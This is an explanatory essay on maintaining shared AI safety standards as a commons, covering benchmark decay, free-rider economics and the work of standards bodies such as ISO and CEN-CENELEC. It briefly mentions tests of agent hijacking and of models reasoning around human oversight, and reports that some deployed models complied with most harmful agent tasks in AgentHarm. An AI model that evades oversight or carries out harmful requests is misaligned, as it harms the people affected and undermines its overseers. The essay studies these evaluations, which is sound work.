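# Governing shared AI safety standards as a commons: who maintains them, who pays, and what contributors get

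## What is a shared AI safety standard, and in what sense is it a commons?

A shared AI safety standard is a document, code or collection of tests that several organisations use to judge whether an AI system is safe enough. Developers apply these standards before they release a model, auditors check companies against them, and governments refer to them in guidance and rules. Most are free to use, but keeping them correct takes skilled people's time year after year. This maintenance consists of repairing, reviewing, revising and retiring parts of a standard after its first release. An organisation can benefit from maintenance without contributing to it.

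A small breakdown from 2024 shows what the work consists of. TruthfulQA is a free test of whether a language model repeats popular misconceptions. Its designers trained two judge models to mark free-text replies, one for truth and one for informativeness (a reply of "I have no comment" fails on informativeness). They built both on Curie, an OpenAI model that OpenAI had taken down by 8 February 2024, according to Ai2's *truthfulqa-info-judge-llama2-7B*, the release page for a substitute judge. The test's questions were as good as before, but a tester who downloaded them that spring could not score a new model's answers as the designers intended, because the judges depended on a model that belonged to someone else.

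Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained two new judges on Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, and gave them away. That fixed the problem, but the record of scores is no longer continuous, because earlier and later scores come from different judges.

Another free test, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), faces the same problem. It gives AI agents harmful tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade parts of the output. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, so anyone who still scores the test in the original way will need a different model to grade those parts by then.

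### Four kinds of standard

People in the field use the word "standard" for at least four things. One is a formal standard, which a standards body writes and revises under published rules. The usual example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Another is a framework or code issued by a government, such as the AI risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These range from voluntary advice to text with legal weight.

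Company documents can become standards without anyone planning it. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) writes a safety policy for its own use, and other companies then borrow its categories or thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. The lab can still change its policy at any time.

Organisations also pool many evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. One example is Inspect Evals, a free collection that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up in 2024 with two non-profit partners, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. UK AISI's catalogue, *Inspect Evals*, includes tests of whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent and whether a model will reason its way around human oversight. The collection's users include the British and American government institutes that test AI models, according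 to Arcadia Impact's autumn 2025 funding appeal, also titled *Inspect Evals*.

These kinds depend on one another, but they fail differently. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, who accept changes and keep the collection usable, follow a written UK AISI standard on how to build a test (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). A written standard goes out of date, and an auditor can go on applying it long after the technology has changed. A test may stop working overnight or, worse, keep running and produce different numbers without anyone noticing. Arcadia Impact lists this last problem among the faults its users met.

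### Rivalry and exclusion

Standards can be classified the way economists classify other goods, by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the provider can keep out those who don't pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a global example of each combination: an oil reserve is a private good (rival and excludable), a satellite network is a club good (excludable but not rival), ocean fish are a common good, which many economists call a "common-pool resource" (rival but not excludable), and a stable climate is a public good (neither).

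| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an hour of a hired auditor's time | Club good: a standard on sale by the copy, or one open only to members |
| **Hard to exclude** | Common-pool resource: the attention of an open project's maintainers | Public good: a free test that anyone can download |

A free test is a public good because a thousand laboratories can run it without using it up, and because copies are hard to recall once they circulate. A paywalled document is just as easy to copy, but its publisher turns away people who do not pay, which makes it a club good. A members-only standard is also a club good, but members typically pay a recurring fee instead of buying the text once, and they may also get to help draft it.

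The people who publish a standard largely choose where it sits on the excludability axis, and they can change that choice. Andriushchenko and colleagues released 308 of AgentHarm's 440 tasks and kept the other 132 private, so a single test occupies two cells of the grid. A copyright claim can also take the choice away. The Inspect Evals catalogue still lists MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, with a note from UK AISI that the dataset was taken down after a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving, a publisher of mathematics courses. MATH measures ability rather than safety, but a safety test that uses other people's material runs the same legal risk.

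Public goods are prone to free-riding, which means using a shared resource without bearing a fair share of its cost. Blomquist and colleagues write that the benefits of AI safety work spread to everyone while the costs fall on whoever does it, so each company or state is tempted to wait for others and too little work gets done. Nearly the same reasoning applies to a test collection, because a lab that relies on a free test before a release gains from every repair to it, whoever paid.

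Free-riding need not be cynical. Many users of a free test probably have no idea that anybody is repairing it.

### How something free to copy can run out

Standards seem unlike the village pasture that the word "commons" brings to mind, because using a standard doesn't use up its text. Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom addressed this puzzle for knowledge in general in 2007. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sums up their answer, the content of knowledge is non-rival, but the labour and infrastructure that store it, check it and track its origins are rival. The paper applies this to AI benchmarks and the software around them, which are non-rival in use but "subtractable" (the commons literature's word for rival) "in maintenance".

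Reviewers' time is the clearest example of a shared resource that can run out, since an hour a maintainer spends on one contributor's code isn't available to anyone else. Arcadia Impact, which ran Inspect Evals under contract to UK AISI, reported that more users and contributors brought more requests, often in the form of code to review. Prominent users sometimes needed an answer within about a day, so Arcadia had to reserve capacity for them. These requests added to the maintainers' workload, whereas people could copy the collection without adding to it.

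A test's validity can also be used up. Developers train models on text from the web, and if a test's questions and answers get into that text, a model can score well from memory, so the score no longer measures what it used to. This is called contamination, and it hurts everyone who relies on the test, including people who guarded their own copies carefully. AgentHarm withholds some of its tasks to guard against this. Andriushchenko and colleagues run those tasks only on their own deployment of a model, so that the model's developer never sees the inputs. They doubt that memorising the public tasks would help a model much, since their grading checks a chain of actions rather than one right answer. Contamination probably does the most damage to tests with short, fixed answers.

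Garrido-Merchán's phrase conflates two processes, wear and decay. Contamination and queues for review are wear, which comes from use. Much of the damage to tests is decay, which comes from changes elsewhere. For example, the loss of Curie would have broken TruthfulQA's scoring even if nobody had ever run the test. Restricting access slows wear but does nothing about decay, which only continuing work can fix.

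Unlike grazing on a pasture, using a standard can also improve it. In support of Arcadia Impact's appeal, Art O'Cathain, an engineer at UK AISI, wrote that bug reports from users of Inspect Evals had helped guide the development of the underlying software. A user who reports a fault clearly, or sends a working fix, may contribute more than they take. If they only patch a private copy, they take nothing away, but everybody else still has the fault.

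The pasture is a fair comparison only up to a point. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay described a pasture open to everyone. Each herder who added an animal kept the whole gain and bore a fraction of the damage, so the herders kept adding animals until the pasture failed. People concluded that only private ownership or outside force could save it. Ostrom replied in 1990 that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She drew eight design principles for lasting institutions from irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had governed for generations. A commons in this sense is a shared resource together with the community that looks after it and the rules that community follows. Garrido-Merchán makes the same distinction for benchmarks. A benchmark with contribution rules, accountable maintainers and a way to retire contaminated items is a governed commons, while one that its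 creators publish and never update is merely open access, and it degrades.

By that test, a free download is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a closed group can govern a standard well and a public file can have no one maintaining it. Inspect Evals has been adding rules as it grows. Anyone may still run its tests, but according to the page for the November 2026 release, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the maintainers accept code changes only from contributors they have approved beforehand, and ask everyone else to report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. Even with such rules, the maintainers of a free test mostly cannot see who has downloaded it, let alone who ought to be helping. Ostrom's cases, by contrast, were bounded communities whose members could see who was taking too much.

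### Creating a standard and maintaining it

Creating a standard is a project with an end date and usually a publication that names its creators. Maintaining it has no end date and leads to no such publication, and its cost grows differently.

Abbas and colleagues describe how Inspect Evals adds and maintains tests. Volunteers spend five weeks converting published tests to the collection's format, in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Each test is converted once, but whenever someone updates its code, somebody has to repeat the manual checks that it still works. The work of adding tests therefore depends on how many the collection adds in a year, while the work of maintaining them depends on how many it already holds. If a collection adds 40 tests a year, retires none, and every test needs the same upkeep, the work of adding tests stays the same each year, but upkeep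 in the fifth year is five times that of the first. Inspect Evals held more than 70 tests in mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

As Inspect Evals grew, its maintainers found that keeping quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable", according to its *About the Register*, and on 8 May 2026 they stopped accepting new test code. New tests now stay in their authors' own repositories and Inspect Evals lists them in a register, so an update to one test can no longer break another. This change shifted the upkeep to test authors more than it reduced it, and Arcadia Impact had already complained that they have too little incentive to do the slow work of checking and engineering.

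Some of the decay comes from routine software updates. In 2025, version 4.0.0 of a widely used data-loading library dropped support for the small scripts that some datasets relied on, and some evaluations stopped working entirely. People who tried to load GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI assistants, got an error message about the change and posted it on the dataset's discussion page at Hugging Face, the company behind the library.

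*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identified 31 safety benchmarks that researchers had published on three topics between November 2022 and November 2024. It tried to run those with public code, giving up on any that would not run after four hours of set-up and debugging. Only 39 per cent worked without modification. That percentage fits 12 out of all 31, but four had no public code, so the share among benchmarks with code was probably nearer 44 per cent.

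The number reflects more than decay, because running a program once cannot distinguish code that has stopped working from code that never worked on anyone else's machine. Chu and colleagues do identify a clear case of decay, in which benchmarks that called OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version could fail when the library moved to version 1.0. They also found that benchmark authors updated their code more often than other safety authors did, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation.

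When a benchmark breaks, the way users repair it may matter more than the failure itself. Each user patches it in their own way, and two papers can then report scores on the same benchmark after running slightly different versions of it. A standard exists to make different people's results comparable, and unshared repairs make them less so, even when each repair is competent.

### What the label leaves open

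A standard can be a commons and still be a poor standard, because the term describes how it is maintained. A community with excellent rules could spend years polishing a test of the wrong thing. On GAIA's discussion page at Hugging Face, several threads came from users who believed that its answer key was wrong. Flaws may matter more in a popular standard, since Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a widely used collection spreads to all the research that draws on it. AgentHarm has a limit that maintenance would not remove. Its agents work with simulated tools, which make the tasks safe to run but also, as its designers say, easier and less realistic than actual crime.

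Calling a safety standard a commons also doesn't establish whether companies will follow it. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran AgentHarm on leading models in 2024, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 per cent of the harmful requests and GPT-4o mini refused 22 per cent. Both models were already available to customers. A test can make such a result public and hard to dispute, but a company that sees a bad score and releases the model anyway has broken no rule of the commons. Whether it faces consequences depends on the law, its customers and what it has promised.

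## Why do companies that rely on a standard pay too little for its upkeep?

Companies that rely on a standard pay too little for its upkeep because each can free-ride on the others. In a 1954 article on public spending, Paul Samuelson argued that a decentralised price system cannot determine the right amount of a public good. Users would hide how much they wanted it, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in *Paul Samuelson*, a 2017 blog post on his work). In *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), Ted Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian analysed what happens when people contribute as much as they like. A small version of their model, with labs in place of people, is enough to calculate a shortfall.

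### Five labs and one test collection

Suppose five labs rely on the same free collection of tests, which M full-time maintainers look after. Their work is worth 2√M maintainer salaries to each lab, so one maintainer is worth 2 salaries, four are worth 4 and nine are worth 6. The square root gives diminishing returns, which seems reasonable because the first maintainer will fix the worst faults.

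A lab acting alone hires another maintainer only if its own gain exceeds the salary. The first maintainer brings the lab a gain of 2 for a salary of 1, so the lab hires one. A second would raise the gain from 2 to 2.83, and that increase of 0.83 is less than the extra salary, so the lab stops at M = 1. (The marginal gain, 1/√M, equals the marginal cost of 1 when M = 1.) The other four labs see that the collection already has a maintainer, and by the same calculation none of them wants to pay for another.

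The five labs together gain 10√M, with a marginal gain of 5/√M, so the best number for the group is M = 25. Acting separately, they fund 4 per cent of that, because each lab correctly works out its own interest and ignores the four-fifths of the benefit that goes to the others.

If each lab had to pay a fifth of every maintainer's salary, it would weigh a gain of 1/√M against a cost of 1/5 for each additional maintainer, and each would want 25 maintainers. So the labs agree about how good the collection should be, but it is difficult to get all five to pay.

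Each lab has a good reason to back out. If one quit and the other four went on paying for five maintainers each, it would have the use of 20 maintainers, worth 8.94 salaries, for nothing. If it stayed, it would net only 5, the 10 it gains minus the 5 it pays. The others might cut back in response, but not by enough to deter it from leaving. When s labs share the cost equally, they do best to fund s² maintainers, which leaves each member a net gain of s and each outsider a gain of 2s. A member of a three-lab group nets 3, but would get 4 by leaving and relying on the two labs that remained. Leaving is also better in any larger group, so no group of more than two holds together. The labs could threaten to stop paying altogether if anyone left, and that would work if they all believed it. But if one of the five did leave, the other four would rather fund 16 maintainers than carry out the threat.

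### When one lab needs the standard most

Labs differ in how much they rely on a given test. If one of the five gains 4√M, twice as much as each of the others, its marginal gain is 2/√M. That equals one salary when M is 4, so the lab funds four maintainers on its own. A fifth maintainer would be worth less than half a salary to each of the other labs, so they fund none. The five labs' combined gain is 12√M, and the best number of maintainers for the group is 36.

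| Arrangement | Maintainers | Net gain of each lab, in salaries | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal labs, one pays | 1 | 1 for the payer, 2 for each of the others | 9 |
| Five equal labs, equal shares | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| One large lab, acting alone | 4 | 4 for the large lab, 4 for each small lab | 20 |
| One large lab, shares in proportion to benefit | 36 | 12 for the large lab, 6 for each small lab | 36 |

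The large lab values the collection twice as much as the others do, but when it acts alone it ends up no better off than they are, because it spends the difference on salaries. The economist Mancur Olson is known for arguing that the member with the most at stake supports the rest. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted that alliances would spend too little overall and that their larger members would pay more than a proportional share, and presented supporting figures from NATO and the United Nations. Unequal groups still do somewhat better than equal ones. The labs here reach 11 per cent of the best number, compared with 4 per cent before.

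Proportional shares would get the labs to 36 maintainers, but only if every lab were honest about how much it gains. If the large lab sent one of Samuelson's false signals by claiming to gain no more than the others, the group would hire 25 maintainers and the large lab would pay for 5 of them, instead of 12 of 36. It would net 15 salaries by lying, compared with 12 by telling the truth.

A company can also gain by announcing its decision first. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analysed a nearly identical model, in which several parties keep a computer system reliable. He found that total effort is the same or lower when they decide in turn than when they decide simultaneously, because the first can commit to paying nothing. Suppose the large lab credibly announced that it would not pay. A small lab would then fund one maintainer, and the large lab would gain 4, the same as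 it nets by funding four itself. If it had slightly less at stake, it would prefer to make the announcement.

Varian also found that the voluntary total stays constant as identical users join, while the best total keeps rising, so a standard becomes more underfunded as it becomes more popular. Ten equal labs would still fund one maintainer, but the best number would be 100. Cheaper maintenance wouldn't close the gap. At half the salary, five equal labs would fund four maintainers when the best number was 100, which is again 4 per cent. In Varian's model, the heaviest user does the work even if someone else, such as a test's original author, could do it for much less.

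Outside money can replace what the labs were already giving. If a government taxed the large lab one maintainer's salary and used it to hire a maintainer, the lab would fund three instead of four, and the collection would have no more maintainers than before. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this complete crowding-out among the surprises of the 1986 paper. A levy would therefore add nothing until it exceeded what its payers already give.

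### Why repairs attract less money than launches

The model so far covers a single period, but a collection needs upkeep every year. If it holds 100 tests and 40 per cent go stale each year, the maintainers must repair or replace 40 tests a year to keep all 100 working. After two and a half years, they have repaired or replaced as many tests as the launch team built.

Without upkeep, 60 of the 100 tests still work after one year, 36 after two and about 8 after five. If the upkeep budget covers ten repairs a year, the collection shrinks towards 25 working tests, where the yearly loss of 40 per cent is also ten tests. A launch with 200 tests would shrink towards the same number, so the long-run size of the collection depends on yearly upkeep and not on the size of the launch.

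*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a benchmark's validity, roughly its power to tell the best models apart. Next year's validity is what remains of this year's plus what renewal adds. In this version, the rate of loss rises as models improve and questions leak. Replacement questions also get more expensive, because only scarce experts can write ones that still separate the best models. As evidence, the paper uses pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that hard questions cost more than easy ones at a given time, but it doesn't measure how fast the cost rises as models improve.

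The 40 per cent is an invented figure, and real rates are hard to find. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks. It counted a benchmark as saturated when its top five models scored near the highest score anyone had reached, and so close together that the differences could be noise. By that measure 29 were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years, so this share can't be read as an annual rate. Most of them also measure ability rather than safety. A saturated safety test could be good news if all the leading models are safe in the way it measures, and its maintainers should then retire it or make it harder. The study found that keeping test questions private made little difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks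 were private.

A funder can approve the cost of a launch once, but upkeep has no end date and doesn't lead to a publication. Neglected upkeep is also harder to notice than an unfunded launch, which leaves people without a test they wanted. If nobody pays for repairs this month, about 97 of the 100 tests still work, so most users notice nothing.

Underfunding can also lead to more underfunding. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how systems for monitoring AI risks decay into periodic check-ins when funding is not continuous. The check-ins give no early warning, so the whole effort looks less worth funding. A half-broken test collection probably loses support in the same way.

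An example from outside safety standards is llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on one's own computer, whose early money ran out. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) reports that the company behind it, ggml.ai, began with an investment that gave it time but could not pay indefinitely for full-time maintenance and the review of new releases. When the company could no longer put those needs off, joining Hugging Face was the easiest solution.

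### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The five-lab model adds up everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work like that, and that how much people free-ride depends on how their efforts combine.

Repairs to a pooled test collection roughly follow the sum rule, meaning that the collection's condition depends on the total work labs put in. An hour from one lab is as useful as an hour from another, provided that both send people who know the code.

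Keeping test questions secret follows the weakest-link rule, under which the lowest effort sets the level for everyone. If five labs hold the same confidential questions, the questions are only as safe as they are at the least careful lab. Labs have less incentive to free-ride here, because a lab that cuts its own effort also weakens its own protection. Varian shows that identical parties can reach the best outcome voluntarily. They can also get stuck with a worse one, since no lab has a reason to be more careful than it expects the others to be.

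When parties benefit unequally from security, the one that benefits least sets the level for all of them. Suppose four labs gain 2√m from a security level of m, the fifth gains only √m, and each pays m for its own precautions. The fifth lab will go no higher than 0.25, so the others won't either, although 0.81 would be best for the group. Something similar can happen with safeguards in general. Mengesha notes that under a proposal from Anthropic, a lab could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards.

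Replacing a lost component is closer to the best-shot rule, under which only the largest effort counts. When TruthfulQA lost its judge models, its users needed one good substitute, and after Ai2 released one, a weaker second would have added nothing. One party has to pay the full cost of the best attempt while everyone else waits. Hirshleifer found that this makes underfunding worse than it is under the sum rule. In Varian's model the two rules give the same result, probably because only one party pays under either rule, so no smaller contributions are lost.

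In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute in turn under each of the three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer also observe that people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

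A lab that wants comparable results has good reason to use the test that others use, but agreeing to use a test doesn't repair it when it goes stale. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, applied to AI a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett that has a separate category for coordination, with examples such as standards for oil tankers and for the measurement of time. Barrett thinks countries need only settle on the same standard, and he sees no need for them to share costs or for anyone to enforce the agreement. This more optimistic view fits the upkeep of safety tests poorly when they go stale quickly, because a standard for measuring time doesn't wear out as clocks improve.

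### Benchmarks and coordination among labs

Esposito and Zhang apply the free-rider argument to AI benchmarks. In their model, a public planner invests in a benchmark's validity until the last dollar brings society a dollar of benefit. A private producer stops earlier because it counts only the fraction of that benefit it can capture for itself. They call this fraction the appropriability parameter, α.

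The five-lab model has the same structure. When the labs are equal, each receives a fifth of the total benefit, so its α is 0.2. When one lab is larger, that lab receives a third. If the benefit grows with the square root of the number of maintainers, a lab acting alone funds α² times the best number, which is 1 maintainer out of 25 for an equal lab and 4 out of 36 for the large one. Even a lab that received half of the total benefit would fund only a quarter of the best number. Other assumptions about diminishing returns would give different figures.

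Esposito and Zhang's underinvestment result depends on α being below 1, which they assume from the start. They list its actual value as an open question, along with whether it varies between kinds of evaluation. They explain why underinvestment is likely but don't estimate how large it is.

The five-lab model leaves out private spending on evaluation. Companies that cannot rely on public benchmarks pay for their own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), human review and monitoring, and each works separately on much the same problem. A lab may therefore spend heavily on evaluation while giving almost nothing to shared upkeep, and if five labs privately fix the same broken test, each pays for the same repair.

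Mengesha makes a parallel argument about coordination, particularly labs' plans for when prevention fails. Good plans benefit society as a whole, but the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, restrict a product or keep staff on standby. Labs also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because writing down what would trigger a response limits their freedom later. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to invest enough between them to avert a climate disaster. When the players didn't know how much was enough, their investment collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Labs that disagree about how much risk is acceptable may be in a similar position.

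As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry where labs, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a common set of scenarios. The registry would itself be a shared safety standard, and somebody would have to keep its scenarios current. Mengesha argues from theory and from comparisons with nuclear safety and public health, and gives no figures for what labs now spend.

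### What contributors buy for themselves

These calculations all assume that a lab cares how well the standard works but not whether the lab itself contributed. Economists have known for decades that this assumption predicts charitable giving badly. Andreoni's *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) showed that, under this assumption, the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows, which is nothing like real charity. Bernheim's *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) similarly concluded that the assumption has "untenable implications". It doesn't fit Inspect Evals either. In the simple model, only the party with the most at stake contributes, yet volunteers with no product to test have spent weeks adding to the collection.

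Companies have more tangible reasons to contribute. A lab that helps write a standard can influence its requirements, learns about them before its competitors do, and may earn a reputation for taking safety seriously. If these rewards are large enough, companies could contribute as much as the standard needs, or even too much.

To include this in the five-lab model, suppose that a lab recovers part of every salary it pays through advantages of this kind, and that they come at its rivals' expense, so the group as a whole gains nothing from them. If the lab recovers 80 per cent, each maintainer costs it a net 0.2 salaries, and it will fund 25 on its own, which is also the best number for the group. At 90 per cent it will fund 100, four times the best number, and at 10 per cent it will fund 1.2.

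The percentage probably varies widely with the kind of work. Drafting determines what a standard will require, so it offers all three rewards. Repairing a broken scoring script brings very little influence or early knowledge, and few people outside the project will hear about it. The same company could therefore overpay for drafting and underpay for repair. Some of the drafting money would also be wasted for the group as a whole, because rivals would send their own experts to pull the text the other way.

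Esposito and Zhang expect a similar imbalance in benchmarks, with companies producing too few independent ones and too many that flatter their own models. They argue that companies have more incentive to influence a benchmark's design when more is at stake in its scores. This incentive is the underlying cause of capture. It also makes funding a poor measure of support for a standard's upkeep, since a company may be paying for influence.

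Reputation may be a weaker motive for upkeep than it first appears. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies underprovide safety research because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit spills over to competitors. He adds that a disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation. That reputation is therefore also a public good, and companies will be tempted to free-ride on it. A company still has reason to spend money on its own reputation, but it can probably improve it more by announcing a new safety test than by fixing an old one.

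Repair does bring some private rewards. People whose names are on a test have some reason to maintain it, which may be why Chu and colleagues found that benchmark creators updated their code more often than other safety researchers did. A lab that needs a test before a release will also fix whatever stops the test from running, and may send the fix to the test's maintainers to avoid reapplying it to every new version. But users make such repairs only when a fault gets in their way, and a wrong answer key or a leaked set of questions rarely does, because the test still runs and produces a score.

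## Who keeps today's AI safety standards up to date?

Formal standards bodies, governments, industry groups and individual AI companies each maintain some of today's AI safety standards, and they work at different speeds. OpenAI issued five new versions of its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, during 2025. The European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act needed more than three years to bring its first one into legal effect. Much of the difference comes from how many parties have to agree. OpenAI can change its document whenever it likes, whereas the European committee needs the agreement of national standards bodies and then has to submit each standard to the European Commission for review.

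| Maintainer | What it maintains | Who does the work | What triggers a revision | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI committee | ISO/IEC 42001 and 43 other standards | Experts from national standards bodies | A periodic review, or a proposal from members | Up to a year from the first formal vote, plus drafting |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European AI committee | Standards behind the EU AI Act | Experts from national bodies and European organisations | A Commission request, or comments left over from the last edition | First AI Act standard: 50 weeks from public enquiry to legal effect |
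| EU AI Office | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Outside experts, with comments from companies and others | A review at least every two years | First edition: about ten months |
| NIST, the US measurement agency | AI Risk Management Framework, "zero drafts" | Agency staff, with public comments | A formal review due by 2028, or a change of policy | No fixed time |
| CAISI, a centre within NIST | Government tests of AI models | Centre staff and partners | New models and new threats | No fixed time |
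| MLCommons | AILuminate benchmark | A working group of companies and academics | New languages and kinds of attack | Two months from version 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on frontier labs' safety practices | Its staff and member companies' experts | No fixed trigger | No fixed time |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | SAFE guidelines for reporting incidents | Five companies led the drafting | Public comments | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
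| OpenAI and Anthropic | Model Spec and Claude's constitution | Each company's own staff | The company's own decision | From six weeks to more than two years between versions |

### Formal standards bodies

SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies send experts to draft its standards, then vote on the drafts. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. It doesn't set a score that any particular model must reach, so it probably goes out of date more slowly than a test does.

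ISO has long required a review of each international standard within five years of publication, in which national bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore due for review by the end of 2028. A committee can start sooner, and SC 42 is already redrafting ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems published in 2023. The current procedural rules, the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), also require every draft that goes to a formal vote to carry a "stability date" on its cover, the date until which the committee expects to leave the text unchanged.

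Reviewing 44 standards every five years means about nine reviews a year. If all 48 drafts became additional standards, that would rise to about 18, but the true number will be lower because some drafts replace existing texts.

A revision goes through the same formal votes as a new standard. Once the committee has agreed on a draft, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on it. The committee's secretariat then has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text, and the central office has up to 12 weeks to send it out. National bodies vote again over six weeks, and the central office has six more to publish. If every step takes the full time allowed, the total is 52 weeks. A draft that passes the first vote and needs no technical changes can skip the second, which cuts the total to 34 weeks. Neither figure includes the time the committee takes to agree on a draft, which can involve several rounds.

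Under the same rules, nobody can make technical changes to a text after it passes the final vote. The central office marks any comments submitted with the votes as "noted for future consideration" and keeps them for the next review. An expert who finds a mistake at that stage may therefore wait years for a correction, unless the committee reopens the standard early.

JTC 21, the European committee, has a harder job because a law depends on its output. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). A standard counts as harmonised only after the Commission has requested it, checked it against the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Without a harmonised standard,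 a company has to prove compliance some other way, which usually costs more.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards organisations' limited resources and the work of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. He added that the regulator wanted standards in areas with no state of the art, so the experts had no established practice to write down. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had already reported in 2024 that it was difficult to agree on new pieces of work and their scope. Smith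 also pointed out that long delays are common in European standardisation. Cement changes much less than AI does, yet the revision of the EU's cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

CEN and CENELEC, the two standards organisations behind JTC 21, responded in autumn 2025. On 30 September their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later the boards told JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. They also allowed a draft to be published after a positive vote at the public enquiry, without the usual second vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as exceptional and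 temporary, intended to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The measures addressed slow consensus more than scarce labour. They sped up the committee's work but added no people, because the drafting group consisted of experts who were already active. The committee will also spend some of the time it saved on maintenance later. Where JTC 21 skips the second vote, it will deal with comments from the public enquiry in the next version, which it has to start preparing immediately after publication. It may then be revising its first standards while it is still finishing the others.

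EN 18286, the first standard approved under the AI Act, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). It was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it "one of the first building blocks". Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come.

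EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It was the fastest of these standards to do so, taking 50 weeks from the start of the enquiry and 41 months from the Commission's request. The citation names the 2026 edition, so a corrected edition would presumably need a new review and citation before it gave companies the same legal protection. Until then, companies would have a reason to keep following the uncorrected text.

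As of 21 October 2026, the rest of the requested standards were still in development. The drafts on Luxembourg's July list cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality, which make up most of the law's requirements for high-risk systems. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. Rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside already regulated products from 2 August 2028. JTC 21 also faces complaints about how it works, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the drafting.

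### Governments

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside this programme. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them. It instead points companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows how to meet the AI Act's obligations for such models. The Commission describes the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's researchers note that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

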